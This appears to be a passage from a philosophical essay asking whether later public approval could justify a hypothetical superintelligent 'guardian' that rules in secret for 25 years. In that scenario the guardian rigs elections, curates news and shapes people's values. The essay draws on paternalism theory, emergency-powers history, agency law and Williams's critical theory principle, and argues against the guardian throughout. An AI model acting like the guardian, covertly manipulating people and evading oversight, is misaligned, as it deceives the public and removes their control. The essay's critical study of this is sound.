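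She can mean any one of these without the others. If the smell came from a blocked drain, she might excuse him and still think he should have rung her first. If the noise happened to frighten off a burglar, she might be glad he broke in even though he had no good reason to. If people voted in year 25 on whether they "approved" of the guardian, the result would mix all four answers together.

### Consent that comes afterwards

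The idea that later consent can make an interference acceptable comes from the debate over paternalism, or interfering with people for their own good. In his 1972 essay *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin described parental power as a wager that the child will eventually see that the restrictions were wise. He called this "future-oriented consent", which concerns "what the child will come to welcome" rather than what the child welcomes now.

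Dworkin meant later approval to limit a power that parents already have. A father is entitled to decide that his daughter will go to the dentist, and considering what she will say at 30 limits how he makes such decisions. It doesn't follow that a stranger may take her because he expects her to approve later. A superintelligence that rules covertly is in the stranger's position, since nobody put it in charge.

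Dworkin was also wary of extending the idea to adults. He saw nothing to gain from disguising interference by arguing, as some philosophers had, that adults are often as ignorant and impulsive as children, so forcing them to act rationally doesn't really oppose their will. For adults he preferred consent in advance, as when Odysseus told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders. People who can't consent to each measure might still consent to a system of elected government that is allowed to protect them from themselves within limits. The people ruled by the guardian have given neither kind of consent.

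Rosemary Carter gave later consent a much larger role. In *Justifying Paternalism*, Carter (1977) proposed a necessary and sufficient condition for justified paternalism based on actual consent, which the person can give before or after the interference. According to Van De Veer's reply, *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (1979), she also counted people who are merely disposed to consent if asked or told a relevant fact. Her earlier thesis, *A justification of paternalism* (1974), denied that consent was enough when it rested on missing information or a logical error, or when someone had distorted the person's preferences to get it.

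If most people would consent on learning the facts, the guardian satisfies the clause about dispositions in year one and never has to tell them anything. The vote in year 25 would only be evidence of a disposition that people had all along. That disposition is close to the hypothetical consent that the guardian could already claim without revealing itself.

Much of what the guardian does isn't paternalism. Dworkin defined paternalism as interfering with a person's liberty for reasons that refer only to that person's good. When the guardian makes a virologist's project fail because the project might start a pandemic, it is protecting other people from her. This might be right, but the reason can't be that she will come to welcome it. Nor can the 80 percent who approve in year 25 consent on her behalf, because they can give up only their own complaints.

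### Whether the consent comes too late

One objection to justifying an act by later approval is that the act is either permissible or not when someone does it. Van De Veer, quoted in Chwang's *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (2009), argues that a person has a right until she gives it up, and that it is "surpassingly mysterious" how her later consent could remove a right she had when the act was done. Van De Veer adds that she might die in a car accident before she could consent, so the morality of the act would depend on chance.

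Chwang replies that an interference can be judged in two ways. On a factual reading, it is permissible if consent does follow. On an evidential reading, it is permissible if the person interfering reasonably expects consent. Consent in advance allows the same two readings. If someone forges a patient's signature, the surgeon has good evidence of consent even though the patient never gave it. Because chance can affect advance consent too, Chwang concludes that it is no special objection to later consent.

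On the factual reading, the vote in year 25 could settle whether the guardian acted permissibly in year 3. But a voter in year 3 would then have to wait 22 years to find out whether it had wronged her. Chwang compares relying on later approval to taking out a bank loan, which a customer can get today because he will repay it later. The comparison doesn't quite work, because the bank also agrees to the loan today. It agrees because it expects repayment, but it will still have consented even if the customer defaults.

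On the evidential reading, only the guardian's expectations when it acted matter. The vote could show that the guardian had forecast well, but its acts would have been just as permissible if a fire had destroyed all the ballots. Chwang accepts that, strictly speaking, consent itself then conveys no power, because the justified expectation of consent is what makes the act permissible.

The guardian can't expect later consent from everyone. Being killed by lightning is bad luck, but a guardian that plans to disclose its rule in 25 years knows that a woman who is now 70 will almost certainly die before then. It could say that she would have consented if she had lived, but Chwang defends later consent partly so that people who interfere needn't rely on hypothetical consent.

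Chwang is more persuasive about what later consent is. For Chwang, consenting means not minding, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation. Consent given afterwards may be much the same as forgiveness. Critics often treat it as gratitude, but Van De Veer gave an example in which gratitude clearly isn't enough. A gang knocks you out, so you miss a plane that later explodes. You can be grateful that you weren't on it and still want the gang taken to court. A man can also consent to eat at his friend's favourite restaurant without wanting to go there.

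This account makes later consent coherent, but it suggests why later consent can't do everything that earlier consent does. If a woman tells her neighbour that he may break down her door, he doesn't wrong her by doing so, and she has no claim against him. If he breaks it down without permission and she later forgives him, she gives up a claim she had. Similarly, people in year 25 could release the guardian from its obligations to them, but doing so would imply that it owed them something.

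Chwang also allows that a refusal at the time of an act may sometimes outweigh consent at another time, especially in sexual relations. Elections may be another such case, because the purpose of a vote is to let people decide before the winner takes office. If the guardian picks the winner, a voter loses that chance to decide, even if she would have picked the same candidate.

The philosopher C. L. Ten considers later disapproval in *Weak Paternalism*, on the Victorian Web. In his example, someone stops a man from crossing an unsafe bridge, and the man afterwards condemns the interference. Ten argues that the interference was not wrong if nobody knew at the time that the man would refuse his consent, but that any further interference would be. If later refusal can't make a justified act wrong, it is hard to see why later approval should justify a wrong one. A refusal in year 25 would still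 oblige the guardian to stop.

### Why gladness proves little

People's gladness about what the guardian did might still be good evidence that it acted rightly. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, explains when such evidence is worth having. One evening Harman was choosing between working on a paper and seeing a film. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she worked, so she concluded that she should. This was good reasoning, since the reason she would be glad was that working was the better choice.

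Harman considers a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby and knows that she will love the child and be glad she had it. Harman thinks that her later gladness will be reasonable, but that she should still wait until she is older. If she waits, she will have a different child, love that one, and be glad of that choice too. Being glad either way doesn't make both choices reasonable, because her life will go much better if she waits.

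Harman says the faulty assumption is a principle called Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, if you reasonably believe you will later have a reasonable preference, and that you won't be a worse judge by then, you should have that preference now. A similar principle may hold for beliefs, because beliefs always aim at the truth, which doesn't change. But preferences depend partly on whom we love, and that changes. The mother at 30 loves a particular person who didn't exist when she was 14, so she couldn't have had those reasons then.

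Harman lists several reasons later gladness can be a bad guide. It may be unreasonable or rest on misleading evidence, problems that an informed and free public is supposed to avoid. It may also come from love for someone, or from an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. The last two would affect nearly everyone in year 25, however well informed.

The guardian's interventions changed who got which job, which towns grew, and who met whom. Even a small change in a couple's week can change which child they conceive, so most children born under the guardian probably wouldn't exist without it. Their parents can't sincerely wish its rule away, even if they think it was an outrage. All of these parents could reasonably be glad of the guardian's rule even if the world would have gone much better without it.

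Giving more weight to stronger approval doesn't help. Harman imagines a woman named Mary who is barely managing with four children and knows that a fifth would make them all considerably worse off. If she has the fifth child, she will be passionately glad of it, because she will love the child. If she doesn't, she will be only mildly glad that she made the prudent choice. She still shouldn't have the child. Similarly, a guardian may win 95 percent of the vote, with crowds in the street, simply because it has ruled for so long that many people have families that wouldn't exist without it.

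A better ballot would ask voters whether, given what they now know, they would want a similar guardian to rule another country in secret for the next 25 years. Harman points out that we can value people as they are and still choose a different start for others. A mother could therefore be glad of her own life and still vote no, and we would learn more about the guardian from her vote than from her gladness.

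Later condemnation might be misleading in the same way. Harman leaves open whether a reasonable aversion could make someone regret an act that was right and had the best results. For example, the guardian might foresee a flood and allow it in order to stay hidden. A father whose daughter drowned in the flood could accept every step of the guardian's reasoning and still wish it had acted otherwise.

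### Vindicated but still wrong

The guardian could make a more modest claim for later approval. The philosopher David Owen distinguishes justification from vindication. Justifying an act requires reasons that someone could give independently and in advance. An act is vindicated if no such reasons were available but the agent, all things considered, has no reason to regret it. The political philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska applied the distinction to state secrecy in *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity*, published on the Blog of the APA in March 2026.

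Governments sometimes keep secrets because national security seems to require it. Mokrosinska considers the defence that officials must be open only until the danger passes some threshold. But unforeseen dangers arise, and officials can always argue that the latest one requires a lower threshold. Eventually the threshold can fall so low that the duty to be open no longer constrains them. The legal scholar Mark Tushnet makes the same point about emergency laws. Even if a legislature lists every emergency that would justify suspending the law, a government can claim that a new emergency justifies setting the list aside.

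*Necessary but Illegitimate* (Mokrosinska, 2022) cites an argument about torture by Alon Harel and Assaf Sharon. They argue that if the law permits torture in extreme cases, an interrogator has to consider it as an option even when he rejects it, whereas in a decent state he should not consider it at all. They conclude that an official might be permitted to break a ban of this kind to avert a catastrophe, but only as a single act that sets no rule for the future.

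Mokrosinska concludes that necessity can at most vindicate secrets that violate a state's basic principles, but can't give the state the authority to keep them. One of her examples is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs without the American public's knowledge. Its defenders say that the survival of democracy made the secrecy legitimate. Mokrosinska would say that even if people are glad the project happened, its necessity doesn't show that anyone had the authority to hide it.

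The act remains wrong because a good result doesn't remove the complaint against it. A voter in year three was entitled to an election that no hidden power had arranged, and she didn't get one. That is still true if the guardian's candidate prevented a war in year nine that might have killed her. The guardian should therefore still apologise to her, and perhaps compensate her. Another superintelligence couldn't cite the good outcome as permission to do the same.

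The argument against thresholds may be too broad, because it would also count against the law of self-defence. That law lets people use violence when they need to, and nobody can list every such situation in advance, yet the ban on assault has survived. One reason is that police and juries soon examine the claim of necessity. The guardian would judge its own claims for 25 years, so the worry about a sliding threshold applies fully to it, even if ordinary law can often keep exceptions from widening.

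Vindication also fits a long programme badly, since Harel and Sharon have in mind singular acts under the pressure of events, whereas the guardian makes thousands of decisions to a plan. The public might vindicate the guardian's prevention of the pandemic but not a profitable trade in year nine that merely kept its operations funded. The public would have to go through the record act by act, because it would learn very little from a single vote on the whole period.

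On Harman's argument, the woman who had a child at 14 may have no reason, all things considered, to regret it. If this were enough for vindication, nearly any act that people had built their lives around would eventually be vindicated. Owen avoids this by making vindication depend on the value the act brought about. The guardian would then have to show that its rule did some great good, and the absence of regret isn't enough by itself to show that.

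### Locke, Jefferson and Lincoln

Rulers have long claimed that emergencies allow them to act first and seek approval later. In the seventeenth century, John Locke argued that the executive had a "prerogative" to act for the public good without legal authority, and sometimes against the law. Gross (2003) explains in *Chaos and Rules* that Locke assumed people tacitly accept this power in advance. They need do nothing more if the ruler uses it for their good, and can only revolt if he abuses it.

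This theory might appeal to a guardian because it requires no vote. But Locke wrote of people "acquiescing" in what their ruler has done, and people cannot acquiesce in the acts of a ruler they have never heard of. A right to revolt would also give people very little protection against a superintelligence.

Thomas Jefferson wanted explicit approval for the Louisiana Purchase. His government agreed in 1803 to buy the territory from France, although he believed that the Constitution gave it no power to do so. In a letter to Senator John Breckinridge, he compared himself to a guardian who invests his ward's money and tells the ward, once he comes of age, "I did this for your good; I pretend to no right to bind you." The ward may disown the purchase, and the guardian must then get out of trouble as best he can.

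Jefferson compared the Louisiana Purchase to a guardian investing his ward's money. The comparison is very close to the hidden guardian's plan, but Jefferson's guardian holds a recognised office and leaves the ward free to reject the deal. The purchase was also public before Congress voted the money for it. Even so, Gross doubts that Jefferson met his own standard, because Jefferson admitted the illegality in a private letter.

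Abraham Lincoln's case is the most famous. After Confederate forces attacked Fort Sumter in April 1861, he called up the militia, blockaded southern ports, and let the army hold some prisoners without bringing them before a judge. In May he enlarged the regular army and navy, although the Constitution gives that power to Congress. Congress was not in session, and Lincoln had summoned it to meet on July 4.

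In his message to Congress that day, Lincoln said that he had taken some of these measures "whether strictly legal or not", trusting that Congress would ratify them. On the detentions, he asked whether "all the laws but one" should fail so that that one law could stay intact, though he also argued that he hadn't broken it. In August Congress approved his orders concerning the army, navy, militia and volunteers, and declared them as valid as if it had authorised them beforehand. Congress didn't mention the detentions, and didn't pass a law on them until 1863.

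The Supreme Court considered the effect of this approval in the *Prize Cases* of 1863, which concerned ships the navy had seized under the blockade. Five justices held that Lincoln had needed no approval, because the war already existed. They added that if he had needed it, Congress's later act was enough, since ratification is legally equal to prior authority. The four dissenting justices thought that the early seizures had been void from the start and that no later vote could make them valid.

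Even the law's best-known example of ratification left the judges divided over whether approval can apply retroactively. It was also a much easier case than the guardian's. Lincoln held an elected office, his main orders were public, and Congress voted less than four months after the first of them. Congress had a choice, although a hard one in wartime, and it approved some measures and left others out.

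### Breaking the law openly

Gross turned this history into a general proposal, the "extralegal measures" model. He thought the two usual approaches to emergencies fail, because officials will ignore a law that makes no allowance for emergencies, and special powers written into the law tend to remain after the danger has gone. He proposed keeping the law strict and accepting that officials will sometimes break it. They would have to admit openly what they had done, and the public would then decide whether to punish them or ratify their acts.

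Gross's main example is a prisoner who has planted a bomb in a shopping centre and won't say where. He would keep the ban on torture absolute, but he expects that the police would torture the prisoner anyway. Afterwards the officer responsible might lose her job or go to prison, or the legislature might pass a law protecting her from prosecution. If a president gave the order, voters might re-elect him after a campaign in which the torture was a major issue. Even then, the prisoner might be entitled to compensation.

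The uncertainty is deliberate, because an official who doesn't know whether the public will forgive her has a strong reason to break the law only when she thinks the danger is extreme. Gross also separates the practical question of what to do from the question of whether any available choice is free from serious wrongdoing. He calls the second the "tragic question", a term he takes from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. The two questions can have different answers, so an official can choose the best course and still have done something she must answer for.

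Early American practice sometimes worked like this. In 1799 Captain George Little seized the *Flying Fish*, a Danish ship, under presidential orders that went further than the law allowed. The Supreme Court held him personally liable, and Congress later paid the damages. General Andrew Jackson jailed a judge in New Orleans in 1815, and a court fined him $1,000 for contempt. He paid the fine himself, and Congress refunded it 29 years later. That delay is longer than the guardian's, but what Jackson did had been public knowledge since 1815.

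Critics have found several weaknesses in the model. Frightened people forgive a great deal, and Gross himself observes that governments usually have overwhelming support in emergencies. The victims are often foreigners or members of an unpopular minority, so the majority may be forgiving harm done to others. The model also relies on officials confessing, but they have strong reasons to deny what they did, as Gross expects the police in his example to do, so it works best with the officials who least need to be held to account.

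The legal theorist David Dyzenhaus objects that Gross's model gives up on governing emergencies by law. Once officials know that the public may ratify illegal acts, they in effect have a new rule to break the law whenever they expect forgiveness. Each ratification then makes the next one easier to predict. Gross could answer that officials already behave this way and that his model at least requires them to admit it. This reply is fair only when officials do admit it.

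Delay would help the guardian answer one of these objections, because by year 25 the danger has passed and people can judge more calmly than Congress could in 1861. But it also removes most of what makes Gross's model work. His official breaks the law "while openly acknowledging" it, so the public can stop her before she does it again. The guardian interferes in election after election before anyone can object to the first. And unless people can punish the guardian against its will, it doesn't face the risk of punishment that is supposed to keep Gross's officials careful.

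### What agency law requires

The most exact rules on ratification come from the law of agency, which deals with people who act for others. If an office manager orders 500 chairs without permission, her employer can refuse the contract or ratify (adopt) it, and ratifying it makes it binding from the start. Government is often compared to this kind of relationship. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, for example, describes citizens as principals (the people for whom someone acts) and their representatives as agents.

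The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006), a summary that American courts often follow, requires the agent to have acted, or claimed to act, on the principal's behalf. The guardian acted on people's behalf, at least by its own account, so it might meet this condition. English law is stricter. In *Keighley, Maxsted & Co v Durant* (1901), a merchant overpaid for wheat in his own name while privately intending to share the purchase with a firm. The firm agreed the next day, then changed its mind. The House of Lords held that the firm had never ratified the contract, because the merchant hadn't told the seller that he was acting for anyone else. A guardian that told nobody whom it was serving would fail for the same reason.

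The principal must also have existed when the agent acted. In *Kelner v Baxter* (1866), the founders of a hotel company bought wine for it before forming it, and the court held that the company could not later ratify the purchase. People born in year ten are in a similar position regarding the election of year three. They can reply that their country existed then, and that citizens may vote on its past acts just as new shareholders may vote on a company's. This seems right for public decisions, but it doesn't let them forgive a wrong to a particular person who has since died.

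Adults of sound mind can ratify a contract only if they could have authorised it in the first place. In *Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Co v Riche* (1875), the House of Lords held that a company could not ratify a contract outside its legal purposes, even if every shareholder agreed. Pozen thinks that a people can't legitimately vote for deep secrecy in advance, so he should presumably also think that they can't legitimately ratify it afterwards. On that view, the guardian's case fails even with unanimous approval.

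Under the *Restatement*, ratification binds a principal only if they knew the material facts, or knew that they lacked some and chose to take the risk. An informed public is assumed to know these facts. In practice, people would need to know what the guardian did, what it knew at the time, which disasters it allowed, and how confident it was that its interventions were necessary. If they ratified its rule and then found a hidden archive, they could withdraw their approval.

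People can't ratify only the part of a transaction that benefits them. An employer who adopts a contract for chairs, for example, has to pay for them. If a superintelligence prevented a war by arranging an election, people may not be able to ratify the peace without also ratifying the arrangement. They could still reject its unrelated currency trades.

Finally, the principal must have a real choice to refuse. Keeping the benefits of an unauthorised act can count as ratifying it, but only if there is a reasonable way to give them back. In 1900 a court held that the owner of the ship *Liddesdale* had not accepted repair work he hadn't ordered merely by taking his ship back, because he could hardly leave it with the repairer. People in year 25 can't return 25 years of peace or the medicines that the guardian helped to invent, so continuing to live in the world it made doesn't show whether they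 accept its rule.

People might also have little choice in the formal vote. Refusing to ratify the guardian's elections could cast doubt on every law, treaty and appointment since year one, so people might ratify all the elections just to avoid chaos. Under the *Restatement*, when a principal ratifies an act to avoid a loss, the ratification doesn't protect the agent against the principal. People could therefore keep the laws and treaties and still put the guardian on trial.

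## Approval from a public the ruler has shaped

Suppose a surgeon operates on a man's brain without asking him, and the operation removes his ability to resent what she did. When he wakes, she explains everything, and he thanks her. If later consent could justify an act, she would have done nothing wrong, and the more she changed him, the safer she would be from blame.

This is the brainwashing objection to subsequent consent. Rosemary Carter gave the natural reply, which is to exclude manufactured consent. Advance consent needs the same exclusion, since a hypnotist could make a patient sign a form before an operation. But later consent is more vulnerable to manipulation because the act itself can produce it, whereas an operation can't cause a signature the patient gave the day before.

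For 25 years, the guardian has chosen which stories reach which voters, and people born under its rule have never known any other news. It hasn't operated on anyone, so whether this undermines the public's approval depends on what is wrong with the patient's thanks.

### When acceptance doesn't count

The best-known answer, from Williams (2005), *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, is that a state differs from a gang because it offers the people it coerces a justification they can accept. The Spartans enslaved the Helots, openly treated them as enemies and offered them no justification, so Williams regarded Spartan rule over them as a kind of continuing war. The guardian is much kinder than the Spartans, but for 25 years it offers no justification either.

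People's acceptance of a ruler's justification isn't always worth much, because they can be "drilled by coercive power itself into accepting its exercise." Williams's critical theory principle therefore disregards acceptance produced by the power being justified. He thought the principle sound but admitted that it is hard to say when power has "produced" a belief.

Williams addressed this difficulty in an earlier book, *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). It describes a society in which one group has more power than another, and both accept a story that makes this seem right. If the stronger group's power is the basic cause of the weaker group's acceptance, that acceptance doesn't make the arrangement legitimate, and the arrangement is to that extent unjust. This holds even when the powerful aren't lying, so the guardian's sincerity is no defence. Williams was more interested in rulers who believe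 their own story than in cynical priests who invent a religion to keep the peasants quiet.

However, power also causes many good beliefs. Most children, for example, learn geography because adults make them go to school. Williams therefore proposed testing a belief by asking whether the people who hold it would give it up if they properly understood how they came to hold it.

He imagined them working through the test in stages. At first they believe that the system is just. They then notice that they believe this only because more powerful people, whom he called the instructors, taught them to. Next they see that the instructors' authority comes from the system, so it is worth something only if the system is just. Finally, they realise that the instructors would probably believe in their own authority whether or not they deserved it, which leaves nothing to support the original belief.

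Students who ask the same questions about their geography lessons still have reason to believe them. The teacher has no obvious motive to lie about Peru's existence, and students can learn from her lessons how to check it without relying on her.

Suppose a voter reads the guardian's record in year 25 and approves, because she thinks that parliaments mostly fail and that quiet expertise works better than open quarrelling. She then learns from the same record that the guardian had been promoting stories about failing parliaments since before she was born. It had a motive to promote them even if such failures were unusual. She may still be right about parliaments, but what she grew up reading no longer gives her much reason to think so.

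Full disclosure is a real strength of the guardian's plan because it lets people judge whether they still approve once they know how the guardian trained them. Rulers seldom tell people this, so the test is usually hypothetical.

But people have to apply this test using the beliefs they already have. Prinz and Rossi's *Political Realism as Ideology Critique* points out that Williams saw this problem. If people check a belief only against their other current beliefs, almost anything passes, but if critics judge it entirely from outside, the test adds nothing distinctive. Williams wanted people to start from their current beliefs and revise them through criticism. But a public that the guardian has taught to find covert management sensible could also find the teaching sensible, even after reading exactly how it was done.

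### Why the fault is circularity

Aytac (2021), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, explains the fault as circular reasoning. Someone who relies on a source to judge that same source trustworthy gains no further reason to trust it. Some circularity is harmless, since nobody can check their memory without using it. It becomes a problem when there is reason to doubt the source, and people have strong reason to doubt a guardian that deceived them for 25 years.

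The guardian cites people's approval to justify its power, but its power helped produce that approval. A bigger majority doesn't fix this. Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true, and a guardian that cites its 95 percent approval is doing something similar.

The genetic fallacy is to conclude that a belief is false because it has a bad history. Rossi (2024), in *Critical Responsiveness*, avoids this by arguing only that discrediting the story behind an institution removes one reason for supporting it, without showing that the institution is bad. On this view, a worthless vote doesn't show that the guardian's rule was bad. The guardian can still cite the pandemic it prevented, but it has to make that case from evidence about the pandemic, without relying on the vote.

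### Whether the fault is moral

Williams was a political realist. Realists think that standards for judging power should come from politics itself, not from an outside moral theory. Prinz and Rossi doubt that the critical theory principle meets this requirement. Williams wrote that the disadvantaged want the most basic kind of freedom, "that of not being in the power of another", which sounds very much like a moral ideal of autonomy. Hall (2015), in *Bernard Williams and the basic legitimation demand*, defends Williams's wider theory against the charge that it relies on unstated moral claims.

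In Rossi's own, epistemic version of the principle, powerful people shouldn't influence culture in ways that make them judges in their own case, because such judges are unreliable. A scholar may be the best critic of her own paper, but a journal editor would be reckless to let her referee it. Likewise, the belief that "father knows best" is unreliable when people learned it in a family run by the father.

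The difference between the epistemic and moral readings matters if a guardian can show that every story it promoted was true and that it selected them fairly. On the epistemic reading, the approval of people who grew up with those stories might then count for something. On the moral reading, the accuracy of the stories doesn't change the fact that these people were in the guardian's power without knowing it.

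One reason to prefer the epistemic reading is that moral judgments may themselves reflect the society people grew up in. *Ideology and Suffering* (2025) describes this as the worry behind the realists' distrust of ideal theories of justice. In year 25 it would be a practical worry, since the guardian may have altered people's sense of what counts as an injustice. But the moral complaint still stands even if the people the guardian has shaped are bad at noticing it, just as the surgeon was wrong to open her patient's skull even though he is a poor judge of his own case.

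Two philosophers, Ilaria Cozzaglio and Amanda Greene, reject the principle. According to Rossi, they hold that support a ruler has generated can still help to make its rule legitimate. They follow the sociologist Max Weber, who thought that every system of authority rests on people's belief in it and that rulers always encourage that belief. On their account, a ruler must act in keeping with the community's values, and people must be able to see that it does. Few theories would be more favorable to the guardian, but even this one does not legitimize its first 25 years of rule, because people who had never heard of the guardian could not see whether it acted in keeping with their values.

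Sleat (2023), in *Against Realist Ideology Critique*, objects more narrowly that although rulers often have an interest in what people believe, it doesn't follow that this interest corrupted the belief. At most it gives us reason for suspicion, which alone doesn't make a belief unjustified. This seems right about the voter's own opinion, which she needn't abandon just because the guardian wanted her to hold it. It helps the guardian less, because the guardian is offering her opinion to everyone else as its justification. A court likewise wants more evidence than the signature when a will's main beneficiary drafted it, even though the will may be genuine.

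### Approval that nobody aimed at

Aytac thinks the principle sometimes condemns too much. Suppose a ruler discriminates against one group, the outsiders, and everyone else comes to feel a bond with the ruler as a result. This could happen easily, since psychologists have found that even trivial divisions into groups lead people to favour their own side. The insiders then accept the ruler's justification out of loyalty. Because power has produced their acceptance, the principle rejects it as a sign of domination. But the ruler exercised this power over the outsiders, and the insiders were only affected by it.

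Aytac compares them to a citizen who hears that the police have arrested a violent man. She starts going out at night and may become careless about other dangers. The arrest has influenced her, perhaps for the worse, but the police haven't coerced her. Aytac therefore adds a condition, so that acceptance fails to count only if the ruler's power alone created it and the ruler also exercised that power, directly or indirectly, over the people who accept.

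Some approval of the guardian would be a by-product like this. Suppose that in year six it ruins a terrorist movement by draining its accounts and turning its leaders against one another. People a thousand miles away grow up less afraid, which makes them more inclined to forgive a powerful machine. The guardian's actions were never aimed at them, so Aytac's version wouldn't reject their approval on this ground.

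Aytac's account would rule out much of this approval on other grounds. The people who gave it read news that the guardian had selected. In Aytac's view, a ruler that intimidates and censors the press also exercises power indirectly over the readers it keeps uninformed, although it never threatens them. The guardian kept its readers uninformed without needing to threaten even the press. Aytac's example also works partly because the ruler shares the insiders' bias and so sees no more clearly than they do, whereas the guardian knows precisely what it kept from people.

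The two arguments also address different questions. Aytac asks whether a state dominates its subjects, and accepts that the insiders' belief is badly founded, while we ask what their approval can justify. A trusting public that nobody has dominated may still be a poor judge, so the objection could show that the guardian does not dominate the public without making the public's vote a better justification for its rule.

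### Every state runs schools

The guardian could also reply that all governments shape the people they rule. Politicians decide what children learn about their country, and most of those children grow up to accept its institutions. If rulers may never shape the people who approve of them, no state is legitimate, and it would be odd to single out the guardian.

Newey (2019) presses this point against Williams in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loops*. A power loop exists when an authority tries to justify itself to people under its power and the attempt is an exercise of that power. Newey thinks such loops are a normal part of politics. Schools teach habits of obedience in every lesson, and this doesn't obviously invalidate people's acceptance of the state, any more than compulsory science lessons invalidate their acceptance of Boyle's law.

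Newey also doubts that the test gives clear answers. To apply it, we have to know whether people would still accept the regime if it hadn't shaped them. Whether people indoctrinated as children would have supported it anyway depends on how we imagine their lives without it, and Newey suspects that people answer according to their existing politics. The test is even harder to apply to the guardian. Without it, many of the voters of year 25 would never have been born, so there is no fact about what they would otherwise have thought.

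Rossi accepts that the epistemic test casts doubt on many familiar arrangements, including states and families, and calls this "a feature of the view, not a bug." That position is consistent, but it means the test hardly distinguishes the guardian from a school board.

A better reply is that influence comes in degrees, and that people's other influences matter too. A pupil in an ordinary democracy hears one version of history from her teacher and another from a grandmother who remembers the previous government. She can also read foreign newspapers and listen to the opposition. These sources are all biased, but in different directions, so she can check each against the others. She could not do this if the government controlled every school and newspaper.

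The guardian deprives the pupil of independent sources more thoroughly than any government has, because it also influences the opposition, the foreign newspapers and the stories that reach her grandmother. Its influence might be very slight, but she doesn't know of any source that it left alone. This is a real difference between her and someone whose only grievance is a patriotic textbook.

### Rousseau's lawgiver

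Jean-Jacques Rousseau faced the same circular problem in *The Social Contract* (1762), when he asked how a people could give itself good laws. Only people who already have some public spirit will approve such laws, but people acquire that spirit by living under them.

Rousseau's solution was a lawgiver, an exceptional person who designs the institutions and so begins to change the people who will live under them. He wrote that the ideal lawgiver would be a superior intelligence that understood all the human passions and felt none of them. Since people can't yet follow the lawgiver's reasons, the lawgiver must "persuade without convincing", which in practice means telling them that the laws come from the gods.

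Few passages in political philosophy come as close as Rousseau's account of the lawgiver to describing a benevolent superintelligence that manages people by deceiving them. But Rousseau gave the lawgiver no power, because he thought someone who controls both the laws and the people will sooner or later bend the laws to suit himself. The lawgiver holds no office, and his proposals become law only if the people freely vote for them. Lycurgus, the legendary lawgiver of Sparta, gave up his throne before writing its laws, and Greek cities often gave the job to foreigners.

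A guardian that followed this advice would propose its reforms and let people reject them in year one. It couldn't also run the elections.

Even Rousseau's lawgiver may fail Williams's test, because people who vote for a law on the gods' authority might well change their minds on learning that a man wrote it. Rousseau treated endurance as evidence of wisdom, arguing that anyone can bribe an oracle but only wise laws last. He was partly right. If people still approved of the guardian's work long after it had lost all power over them, their approval would be better evidence than a vote taken while it ruled. But bad institutions can also last for centuries, especially when they are good at raising people to accept them.

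### The grateful child

Parents shape their children far more deeply than most governments shape their citizens, and we don't usually dismiss a grown daughter's gratitude as the product of brainwashing. In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children hold some rights in trust until they are old enough to use them. A child can't yet choose a career or a religion, but her parents can wrong her now by preventing her from ever doing so.

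Feinberg saw that it is circular to say parents should do whatever the future adult would want, because how they raise their daughter helps decide which adult she becomes. If they drill her at the piano, she may become a grateful pianist, but with a different upbringing she might have become a grateful farmer, so her gratitude doesn't show which life they should have prepared her for.

Feinberg thought this circularity was less of a problem than it looks. Even a small child has inclinations of her own, and parents can follow these while keeping her main options open. As she grows, she plays a larger part in shaping who she becomes. On this view, her later approval of her upbringing counts most when that upbringing left her able to withhold it.

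Matthew Clayton is stricter. In *Justice and Legitimacy in Upbringing* (2006), he argues that parents, like states, hold power over people who can't simply leave, and should use it only for reasons that people of different faiths could accept. He thinks raising a child as a member of a religion violates her independence at the time, and that her later endorsement can't change this, even if she is by then quite capable of leaving and happily stays. Many parents would find this much too demanding, but it shows that one can take a person's later autonomy seriously and still think she was wronged before she had it.

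Parents have an excuse for shaping their children, because somebody has to bring a child up and there is no neutral way to do it. The guardian lacks that excuse, since the adults of year one didn't need bringing up and the children born in year ten already had parents. By Feinberg's standard, the guardian's record would be mixed, because it prevented a nuclear war that would have closed every option a child had, but it also denied everyone who grew up under it the option of living in a country that governed itself.

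### Which influences taint approval

So far, "influence" has covered everything from preventing a war to picking a president. These acts don't all damage people's judgment in the same way, and some may improve it.

If the guardian removes the lead from a city's water pipes, the children there will think more clearly and may also be grateful. Their gratitude is for a real benefit, and they have become better judges, so it would be unreasonable to discount their opinion because the guardian made them healthier. But the timing of a benefit can undermine the resulting approval, for example if the guardian holds back a cancer drug until the month before the vote to win support.

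Selecting information doesn't interfere with how people reason, but it leaves them reasoning from poor information. Disclosure can repair part of the damage, because the guardian can release the stories it buried, but the conclusions people drew over 25 years are much harder to undo. A woman who gave up on politics at 20, after reading about one corrupt minister after another, may learn at 40 that the guardian chose those stories for her, but she will still have spent 20 years not paying attention to politics.

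Changing people's values does more lasting harm to their verdict than misinforming them, because their values determine how much weight they give the facts. Someone who no longer cares much about self-government can read an honest account of a rigged election and not object. A change of values can be legitimate, as when someone is argued out of a prejudice and is glad of it. It becomes a problem when it bypasses people's reasoning, for example through two decades of films in which the machine is always the sympathetic character.

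The last kind of influence can taint the public's verdict without changing anyone's mind. In a country where half the political commentators trust powerful machines and half don't, the guardian could quietly help the trusting ones get newspaper columns and university posts. Each could honestly say that the guardian had nothing to do with her opinion, but the public debate in year 25 would still be lopsided. In this case, Williams's test has to be applied to the public as a whole, by asking how these commentators got their positions.

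The same problem is more acute among office-holders. In the running case, the guardian influences elections, so the politicians who organise the vote on its rule, and the judges they have appointed, partly owe their jobs to it. The problem arises even if they don't know this and feel no loyalty, because the guardian still preferred them to their rivals.

### What secrecy adds

Open influence can be as powerful as hidden influence, as dictators have shown by putting their portraits in every classroom. Secrecy helps the guardian in one respect, because children cannot be taught to praise a ruler nobody knows exists. If the guardian had also avoided promoting stories about benevolent machines, its public might be less biased in its favour than most dictators' subjects are.

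But people can make allowances for influence they know about. A reader who knows who owns her newspaper can read its editorials on tax more sceptically, or buy a different paper. After the revelation, people can try to make the same allowances, but few of us could list which of our opinions came from which article, let alone undo the influence.

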